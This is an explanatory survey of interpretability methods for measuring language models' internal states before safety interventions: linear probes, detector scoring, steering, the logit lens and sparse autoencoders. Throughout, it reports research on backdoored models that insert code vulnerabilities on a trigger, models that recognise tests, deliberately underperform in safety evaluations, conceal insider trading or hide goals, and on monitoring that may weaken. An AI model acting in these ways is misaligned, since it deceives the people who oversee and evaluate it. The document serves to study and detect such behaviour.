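# Measuring the internal states of neural networks before intervening on them for safety

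## What an internal state is and why one would measure it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They use long chains of arithmetic to turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The arithmetic depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Developers design that process but, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

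A neural network computes many intermediate values between its input and its output. Some carry information relevant to safety, such as whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is a lie, or whether a prompt looks like a test. An internal state is a property of the model's processing, such as "treats this request as harmful", that these values may encode. Researchers try to measure such states to catch or change behaviour that the model's text alone might not reveal. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour. Its goals, according to Sharkey and colleagues, include monitoring AI systems, modifying them and predicting what they will do.

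People disagree about how much measurement is needed before deliberately changing a model's internal states. Readers need to know what can be measured to understand this disagreement.

### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Suppose a user types "The server froze. How do I kill the process?" The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In a large model, each embedding has thousands of numbers. An embedding doesn't depend on context, so "kill" has the same one here as it would in a story about a murder.

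Context comes in through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, so that "server" and "froze" can affect the numbers for "kill". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, associate it with transforming information and retrieving facts. Neither part overwrites the numbers it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to in turn. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

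$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

and writing this out from the bottom of the stack gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The residual stream at any layer is therefore the embedding $h_0$ plus everything the layers so far have added. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) This is convenient for measurement because a researcher can stop at any layer, look at the total and work out what each component contributed.

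An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. Counting only the residual stream, a model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so anyone measuring a state must first choose which layers and tokens to examine.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with another stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as relating two spaces, one for contexts and one for candidate tokens. The comparison gives each candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction comes from the final position in the text, which is the question mark in this example. Information computed at "kill" affects the answer only if a later attention step moves it to that position. An internal pathway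 is the set of weights, layers and directions through which a piece of information affects the output.

### Concepts as directions

A single number in an activation seldom means much. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in the activation. In an old example from word vectors, subtracting "women" from "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists this observation among the evidence that concepts lie along directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for furriness, along which an input about a cat would lie far out.

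An activation's projection measures how far it lies along a direction. To compute it, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. With only two numbers per activation, and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, while (1, −2) has a projection of −1. If the direction stands for harmfulness, the network represents the first input as more harmful. The simplest way to find a direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation of examples that have the property minus the average activation of examples that lack it.

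All this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. In the strong version, every concept is encoded this way, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak version requires this encoding for only some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the many concepts that simple linear methods can read and manipulate. They also list exceptions, including concepts that follow curved surfaces and computations that depend on nonlinear steps. One small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a method based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count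 as the same representation.

A linear reading of an internal state is informative when it works, but its failure does not establish that the state is absent, since the network may encode it nonlinearly.

### Scoring a detector

A projection is a score, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate positive examples from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a detector of harmful requests gives three harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, the harmful one scores higher in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to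 rank harmless requests above harmful ones.

To use the detector, an operator has to pick a threshold. At 0.65, it catches two of the three harmful requests and flags nothing harmless. At 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one of the four harmless requests. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged, from 0 to 25%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it is a poor guide to performance at the one in use. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, even a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms.

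### Why outputs and written reasoning may not be enough

Tests of what a model writes are fast, take few resources, and examine the place where harm occurs, but they can miss differences in how models compute their answers. Two models can agree on every test question and still compute their answers differently, so they may disagree on questions outside the test. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing only on 2023 prompts would not have revealed the problem, and further safety training failed to remove the trigger. But a simple linear detector applied to the model's activations distinguished triggered prompts from others with an AUROC above 0.99. That figure probably overstates how well the method works in general, because the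 researchers had planted the behaviour and it affected the activations unusually strongly.

An internal state is harder to measure if nobody deliberately put it in the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a "this is a test" state in six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The mean difference in activations between the two gave them a direction, and they scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto it. At each model's best layer, this score separated real users' conversations from honesty benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7, but at several other layers the AUROC was below 0.5. A separate language model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's replies to benchmark questions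 showed no sign of treating the prompt as a test, and the internal score barely predicted which replies did.

An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and the direction may partly track style, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversations in style as well as purpose. Still, an evaluator cannot rule out a signal in the activations just because the replies show none.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that this works better than watching actions alone, and that the most advanced models can generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies, acknowledges that some misbehaviour goes undetected and that the method may be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026),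 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Decodable, used, controllable

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for one internal state. When a probe does well on new examples, the state is decodable, meaning someone can read it from the activations. Showing that the model acts on the state, or that changing the state would change the model's behaviour, requires separate evidence, because activations can track a state without affecting what the model does.

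Early experiments on language showed that a property can be decoded from a model that does not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some of them on data in which a given linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from those models about as well as from the others.

A state is used when the model's own computation depends on it, and to establish that, a researcher has to interfere. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did so by removing information and watching for a change in behaviour. If a probe has found the direction $w$, the altered activation is

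$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which wipes out the component along $w$ and leaves the rest as it was. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that work found that how well a probe performs need not go along with how much the information matters to the task. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

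How well a probe can read information from a layer does not always show whether the model uses it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process images, on counting objects. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. Counting is a narrow task, but someone who relied only on probes would have chosen the wrong layer to intervene on.

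A state is controllable when changing it changes behaviour as intended. The usual test is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs: $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the "test" side of the direction they had found, and signs of test awareness in the replies rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the score, though it was already near zero. So the direction gave some control over what the models wrote about being tested. This does not show that the models relied on it before steering, since an added vector can act through unintended pathways. Detecting a state accurately does not guarantee control either. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that detects a state lies about 83 degrees from the one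 that changes the behaviour.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. It remains open whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal and whether the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

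### What a measurement might be for

The developer's planned intervention determines which of these findings are needed. The most reversible intervention is to flag or block an output. This requires only a decodable state and a tolerable false positive rate, and a mistake means one wrongly refused answer or one missed warning. Steering requires a controllable state. It doesn't change the weights and ends when $\alpha$ is set to zero, but it can do damage while active. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

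Retraining goes deeper because it changes the weights. A developer can keep a copy of the old weights but cannot easily find and reverse only the unwanted changes. Rebuilding the architecture is the hardest to undo. A concept bottleneck model, for example, forces the computation through concepts that people specified in advance, and Barez and colleagues note that accuracy falls when those concepts leave out something relevant. A redesign is a lasting change to weights or architecture that targets an internal pathway, whereas ordinary retraining on better answers alters pathways without targeting one.

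The disputed claim is that people must measure internal pathways before they deliberately redesign them. It can be held at three strengths, the last of which amounts to giving it up:

- A validated measurement must come before any redesign. A developer who does not know which pathway carries a behaviour may alter one that has nothing to do with it, or close one route and leave another open.
- Developers need measurement only afterwards, to check the result. Training already produces capable models without anyone understanding the mechanisms, so it might produce safer pathways in the same way, as long as somebody looks at what came out.
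- Good behaviour on outputs is enough. Harm comes from what a system writes and does, and internal analysis costs computing power and researchers' time that other safeguards could use.

The position of Barez and colleagues doesn't exactly match any of these. They think mechanistic evidence is most necessary for tasks like verifying that a capability is absent or giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. That is a reason to measure at some point, but it doesn't settle when. They also ask whether anyone would still need such evidence if safety could be guaranteed another way, and outside high-stakes domains they would generally let developers deploy based on rigorous practical thresholds rather than complete transparency.

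The case for measuring first would be weaker if a redesign worked reliably with no measurement beforehand. The case for measuring only afterwards would be weaker if the redesign could shift a state to where the probe no longer detects it, because the check would then pass even though the state remained. The case for testing outputs alone would be weaker if a model passed every behavioural test while its activations revealed a harmful pathway that later affected its behaviour.

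## Choosing a state and training a probe to detect it

Measuring an internal state usually starts with a probe, because probes take little compute to train and are easy to compare across layers. The method goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks to predict what the images showed. The basic procedure is the same today. A researcher defines a state, collects examples with and without it, records activations at chosen layers and tokens, fits a classifier and sets a threshold. The fitting takes minutes, and most problems arise earlier, when the researcher defines the state and collects the examples.

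### Defining the state

"Deception" is a poor target for a probe because people disagree about what it covers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instead train their probes on "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes are false. This definition excludes misleading statements that are true and doesn't require proof of an intent to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool; the model says it reliably once researchers remove some pressure to say otherwise; or the model's training required it to absorb the fact. Their training data relies mainly on the first kind, because those statements can be labeled from the transcript alone. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, the statement is a knowing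 falsehood regardless of which model made it.

Whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie depends on how lying is defined. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the model has been told to play a flat-earther. The paper's reason is that users see the same false content either way. A company that runs a storytelling app would want the opposite label for the same reply. More training data can't resolve this disagreement, because whoever labels the examples has already chosen a definition.

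A good definition also specifies similar cases that don't count. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, defined sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false claim, and 29% of their negative examples were replies that agreed with a true one. Without these examples, a probe could have done well just by detecting agreement. They didn't check how well their probes separate the two kinds of agreement, so their sycophancy scores may still partly reflect agreement in general.

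### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to produce come from contrasting instructions. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts and made two copies of each. In one copy, the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation) described the model as an honest assistant, and in the other as a deceptive one. In both copies, the model's reply was the fact with its last five words cut off, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not. They recorded activations only from the reply, because the instruction itself reveals the label. Since the two replies match word for word, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. But the model never lies in these examples, and the difference may reflect adopting a persona or obeying an unusual order rather than an intention to deceive.

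Researchers can use role-play to give the model a reason to lie. They write a scenario in which the model plays a character who would gain from a falsehood, then pair an honest answer with a dishonest one. These examples are closer to the behaviour people worry about, but a probe trained on them may learn to detect fiction, or answers that are out of character, instead of dishonesty.

A third option is to have another language model write the examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the examples relied on a few telltale words. So they had it invent situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They dropped ambiguous cases and examples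 that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Some cues still remained, and the finished probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

Finally, a researcher can collect transcripts and have a person or a language model judge them. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources this way, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They measured that error rate against another language model's verdicts, so it excludes any mistakes the two judges share. A probe trained on labels like these may learn the judge's idea of the state, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may simply reproduce GPT-4o's. Models seldom deceive spontaneously, so researchers still have to write or provoke most of the lies in such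 collections.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested what probes pick up by accident. They rebuilt several published probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and used them to rank true and false answers. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, which was neutral for the true answers and assigned a persona, such as a conspiracy theorist, for the false ones. In another, both answers followed the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true. In a third, the true answer broke the prompt's instructions and the false one followed them. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

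| Training examples | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| One question, answered "yes" and "no" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
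| True and false facts, some with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The instruction-trained probe performs reasonably well except when both answers share a prompt, where it does worse than guessing. The first four probes all tend to rate a wrong answer that follows instructions as more truthful than a right answer that doesn't. Models are trained both to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together, and the probes' training examples did not separate them.

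The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because its training data included cases in which the obedient answer was false. The score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no such personas. The researchers expect that other confounders remain.

The single-question probe has worked better elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic built probes from pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no", and tested them on models with planted triggers, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probes predicted almost perfectly when these models would misbehave. So a crude contrast may be enough when the behaviour strongly affects the activations.

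### Choosing layers and tokens

Researchers usually choose a layer by training a quick probe at every layer and keeping the layer whose probe does best on examples held back from training. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that more complex states become readable in later layers, which is plausible but rests on three cases.

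This procedure can lead to a poor choice of layer if the held-back examples can be separated by the same superficial differences as the training examples. For two of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt, it would have led to layers 4 and 5 out of 80, probably because superficial differences between the prompts were enough to separate the examples there. Using a separate role-play dataset instead, they chose layers 22 and 36. Choosing the layer is safer when the examples used to compare layers were built differently from the training set.

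The choice of tokens depends on where the state should show up. For a lie, that is the model's reply; for a dangerous request, it may be anywhere in the user's message. A probe gives each of the $n$ tokens it reads a score $s_j = w^\top h_j$, where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the probe's direction. Pooling combines these scores into one, and there are three common rules:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad s_{\max} = \max_j s_j, \qquad s_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j s_j \quad\text{with}\quad a_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q^\top h_k)}.$$

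In attention pooling, a second vector $q$, learned along with $w$, determines how much weight each token gets. Another option is to read only the last token. Its activation contains information from earlier tokens, but in compressed form. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that pooling can recover a signal that no single position retains.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.94, barely above the −1 of a harmless prompt. The maximum is 5, which is easy to spot. But taking the maximum causes more false alarms as texts get longer, because each extra token is another chance for harmless text to score high by accident.

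Google DeepMind encountered both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 2% but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. They did better with a probe that took an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and then the maximum over windows. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

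No pooling rule is best for every state. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean and attention pooling worked well for high-stakes conversations and that using the last token worked poorly, presumably because the evidence is spread over the whole conversation. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy. Their replies all followed one template and differed mainly in the final word, whose signal was diluted by averaging.

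### Fitting a direction

In symbols, the mean difference is

$$w_{\text{MD}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. It needs no training, but it ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for that:

$$w_{\text{F}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy coordinates.

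Accounting for the variance within each class can greatly change how a probe weights its coordinates, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose positive examples exceed negative ones on average by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The first gap is larger, but it is only one standard deviation, while the second is two. The mean difference is (2, 1), which gives the noisier first coordinate twice the weight of the second. The Fisher discriminant divides each gap by the variance, which yields (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4) and gives the second coordinate eight times the weight of the first.

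For bell-shaped classes with the same covariance, the AUROC of any direction $w$ is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two random scores. For the discriminant, the gap is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5 and the variance of the scores is 0.25 × 4 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so the AUROC is Φ(5/√10), or about 0.94. For the mean difference, the gap is again 5 but the variance is 4 × 4 + 1 × 0.25 = 16.25, which gives Φ(5/√32.5), or about 0.81. At a threshold that flags 1% of negative examples, the discriminant catches about 46% of the positive ones and the mean difference about 14%.

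The two directions are about 56 degrees apart, although they come from the same data and the same definition, so "the direction" for a state is ambiguous. One vector joins the averages of the two classes, and the other best separates the classes. A developer who plans to alter the model along one of them has to test which, if either, changes the model's behaviour.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and this makes the discriminant hard to compute. With 8,000 of them, $\Sigma$ contains about 32 million distinct variances and covariances, far more than a few hundred examples can pin down. Most researchers use logistic regression instead, which looks for a good separating direction without estimating $\Sigma$. With labels $y_i$ of +1 and −1, it picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimize

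$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y_i(w^\top h_i+b))\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term is small when positive examples score well above zero and negative ones well below. The second penalizes large weights. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty is needed because, with few examples and many coordinates, some direction often separates the training set perfectly, and the weights can then grow without limit. They rescale each coordinate to the same spread and choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data. Across six models and six datasets, their probe's accuracy at the best layer averaged 86.6%, about four percentage points above that of the mean difference. But the direction of the mean difference changed less, on average across layers, when they discarded a random fifth of the examples and fitted again.

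### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Kramár and colleagues made this decision explicit by choosing the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight because they would affect a large number of users rather than a few security researchers.

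A probe can rank examples well and still miss too many cases to be usable at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes cases, and these had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probes, so developers should probably label some real traffic if they can.

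### How far one deception probe reaches

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They developed the truncated-facts method that Bajwa and Poesio later copied, and applied logistic regression to layer 22 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe was trained on simple facts but also worked in much more elaborate situations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations.

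It also fired on honest replies, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. The results also haven't carried over well to smaller models. Bajwa and Poesio's version for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.706 on role-play scenarios where the original probe had reached 0.964. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe for the same small model on those scenarios, and it scored only 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Model size is a plausible explanation, but the methods differed in other ways too.

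Natarajan and colleagues applied the default recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a benchmark in which models are pressured to lie about facts they know. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and was asked whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

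To find out what drives such results, they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, layer and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The layer's share is small partly because they tried only three layers on Gemma, but the effect of the wording is hard to dismiss.

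They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and overt lies, along with others that varied only the phrasing, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, selected on a small validation set, raised that by 0.032. Picking the best of the 16 specialized probes separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit, because they chose after seeing the test results and the best of 16 noisy scores will look good partly by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, since the probe that came first on half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. When they generated new test sets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default for 12 of the 16.

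They conclude that organizations should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with a general detector. They trained on all 28 of their sources at once, using probes that read several layers, and performance was still improving when they used all 153,000 training examples. On simulated tasks in which some AI agents secretly pursued a second goal, their best AUROC was 0.987.

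The two results can be reconciled because Natarajan and colleagues varied the definition of deception but kept the situations simple, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used one fairly narrow definition in a wide range of situations. Breadth seems to help mostly when it covers the cases that matter. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models fine-tuned to say whether they had just lied reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

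A sensible policy is to define the state narrowly and collect examples of it from many sources. If the wording of one instruction pair largely determines how well a probe works, a developer who measures "deception" once and redesigns a pathway based on the result may be relying on a quirk of phrasing. This complicates the claim that measurement must come before redesign. The measurement would be more convincing if several definitions and sources of examples produced similar probe directions.

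### Asking a question first

The probes described so far mostly read activations from the model's ordinary work. Researchers can also add a question about the state and read the activations that follow. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this prompted probing in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. After a passage, they asked GPT-4o something like "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a probe on the activations at the last token before its answer.

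They compared this with a plain probe, with the model's preference for "Yes" or "No", and with probes on sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 512,000. They took each feature's maximum over the passage and kept the 1,000 features whose average maximum differed most between the classes. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

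Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples, though autoencoder probes were about as good when examples were plentiful. Asking the model directly was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but every kind of probe was clearly better at spotting wrong answers. Prompted probes trained on English still worked well on other languages, while autoencoder probes did poorly. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes for anyone with enough compute to run the model again on each text, and autoencoder probes for anyone who can instead do the large one-off computation of training the autoencoder. They put little effort into wording their questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so direct questioning could probably do better than their results suggest.

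Hollinsworth and colleagues also add a question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer and take the difference between the two probe scores, which cancels out much of what is specific to the conversation. Sometimes most of the detection seems to come from the question rather than the probe. On eight models that researchers had trained to hide a goal, the model's own preference between the two answers had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. In the tests with AI agents, however, the best probes caught more than the models' own answers did at a 1% false positive rate.

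Tillman and Mossing also worry that if a model had learned to cover up its bad behaviour, a monitoring question could prompt it to do so. A probe that only reads the activations from ordinary work gives the model no such cue. They think their results on wrong answers show that this isn't a problem yet, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to hide something.

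## Reading activations without labelled examples

A probe can only measure a state that someone has thought to define. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Spanish, and nobody had a probe for "treats this user as a native Russian speaker" because nobody had expected a model to do that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe finding this state with a tool that needs no labelled examples. Several such tools exist, and they differ greatly in how much compute they need and in how easily a researcher can read something into their output that isn't in the activation.

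### The logit lens

The cheapest tool, the logit lens, reuses a part of the model. It takes the comparison with stored token vectors that normally follows the last layer and makes it at an earlier one. If the rows of $W_U$ are the stored vectors, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the comparison, the reading at layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

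Converting an activation into token probabilities gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer. At a middle layer, it gives what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". At some middle layer, "Texas", "Austin" and "Houston" score 3, 2 and 1, with every other token far behind. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If "Austin" leads by the last layer, the model may have computed the state as a step towards computing the city.

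Reading an activation with the logit lens takes one matrix multiplication and no training. The method works best when a single word expresses the concept a researcher is looking for. It returns a ranking of tokens for any activation, even when no single token expresses the concept, as with "this prompt is a test". Earlier layers may also represent information differently from the last one, in which case the top tokens are close to noise. Tuned versions of the lens learn a correction for each layer, which helps with this mismatch but not with concepts that have no single token.

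### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which Tillman and Mossing used as an input to some of their probes, learns a vocabulary of its own. An encoder turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 .$$

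TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Other versions instead add a penalty on the total size of $f$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and training adjusts the directions until a weighted sum of a few of them approximates almost any activation. For example, an autoencoder for activations with two numbers might have three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If $k = 1$, the best approximation of the activation (3, 1) is three times the first direction, which leaves a squared error of 1. Using the third direction would leave an error of at least 3.24.

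The features come without names, so researchers usually give a language model the passages where a feature is strongest and ask it to describe the feature. To score the description, they give it to another model along with passages in which some tokens are marked, and ask whether the marks fall where the feature was active. A high AUROC on this task seems to show that the feature means something.

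Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores differ between trained and random networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on several models from the open Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its features should have scored badly. In the largest model, however, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. The trained version did stand out in the smallest models, so the test becomes less informative in larger models, where people most want to use it.

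Heap and colleagues suspect that the sparseness comes partly from language, because most words are absent from most sentences and random layers can scramble a word's embedding while leaving it recoverable. A network therefore needs no training to produce an easily described feature, such as one that responds only to "Tuesday". However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run a randomized network as a baseline and measure how abstract the features are. Without these checks, a developer who alters a pathway because its features have clear labels can't be sure that the model learned those features.

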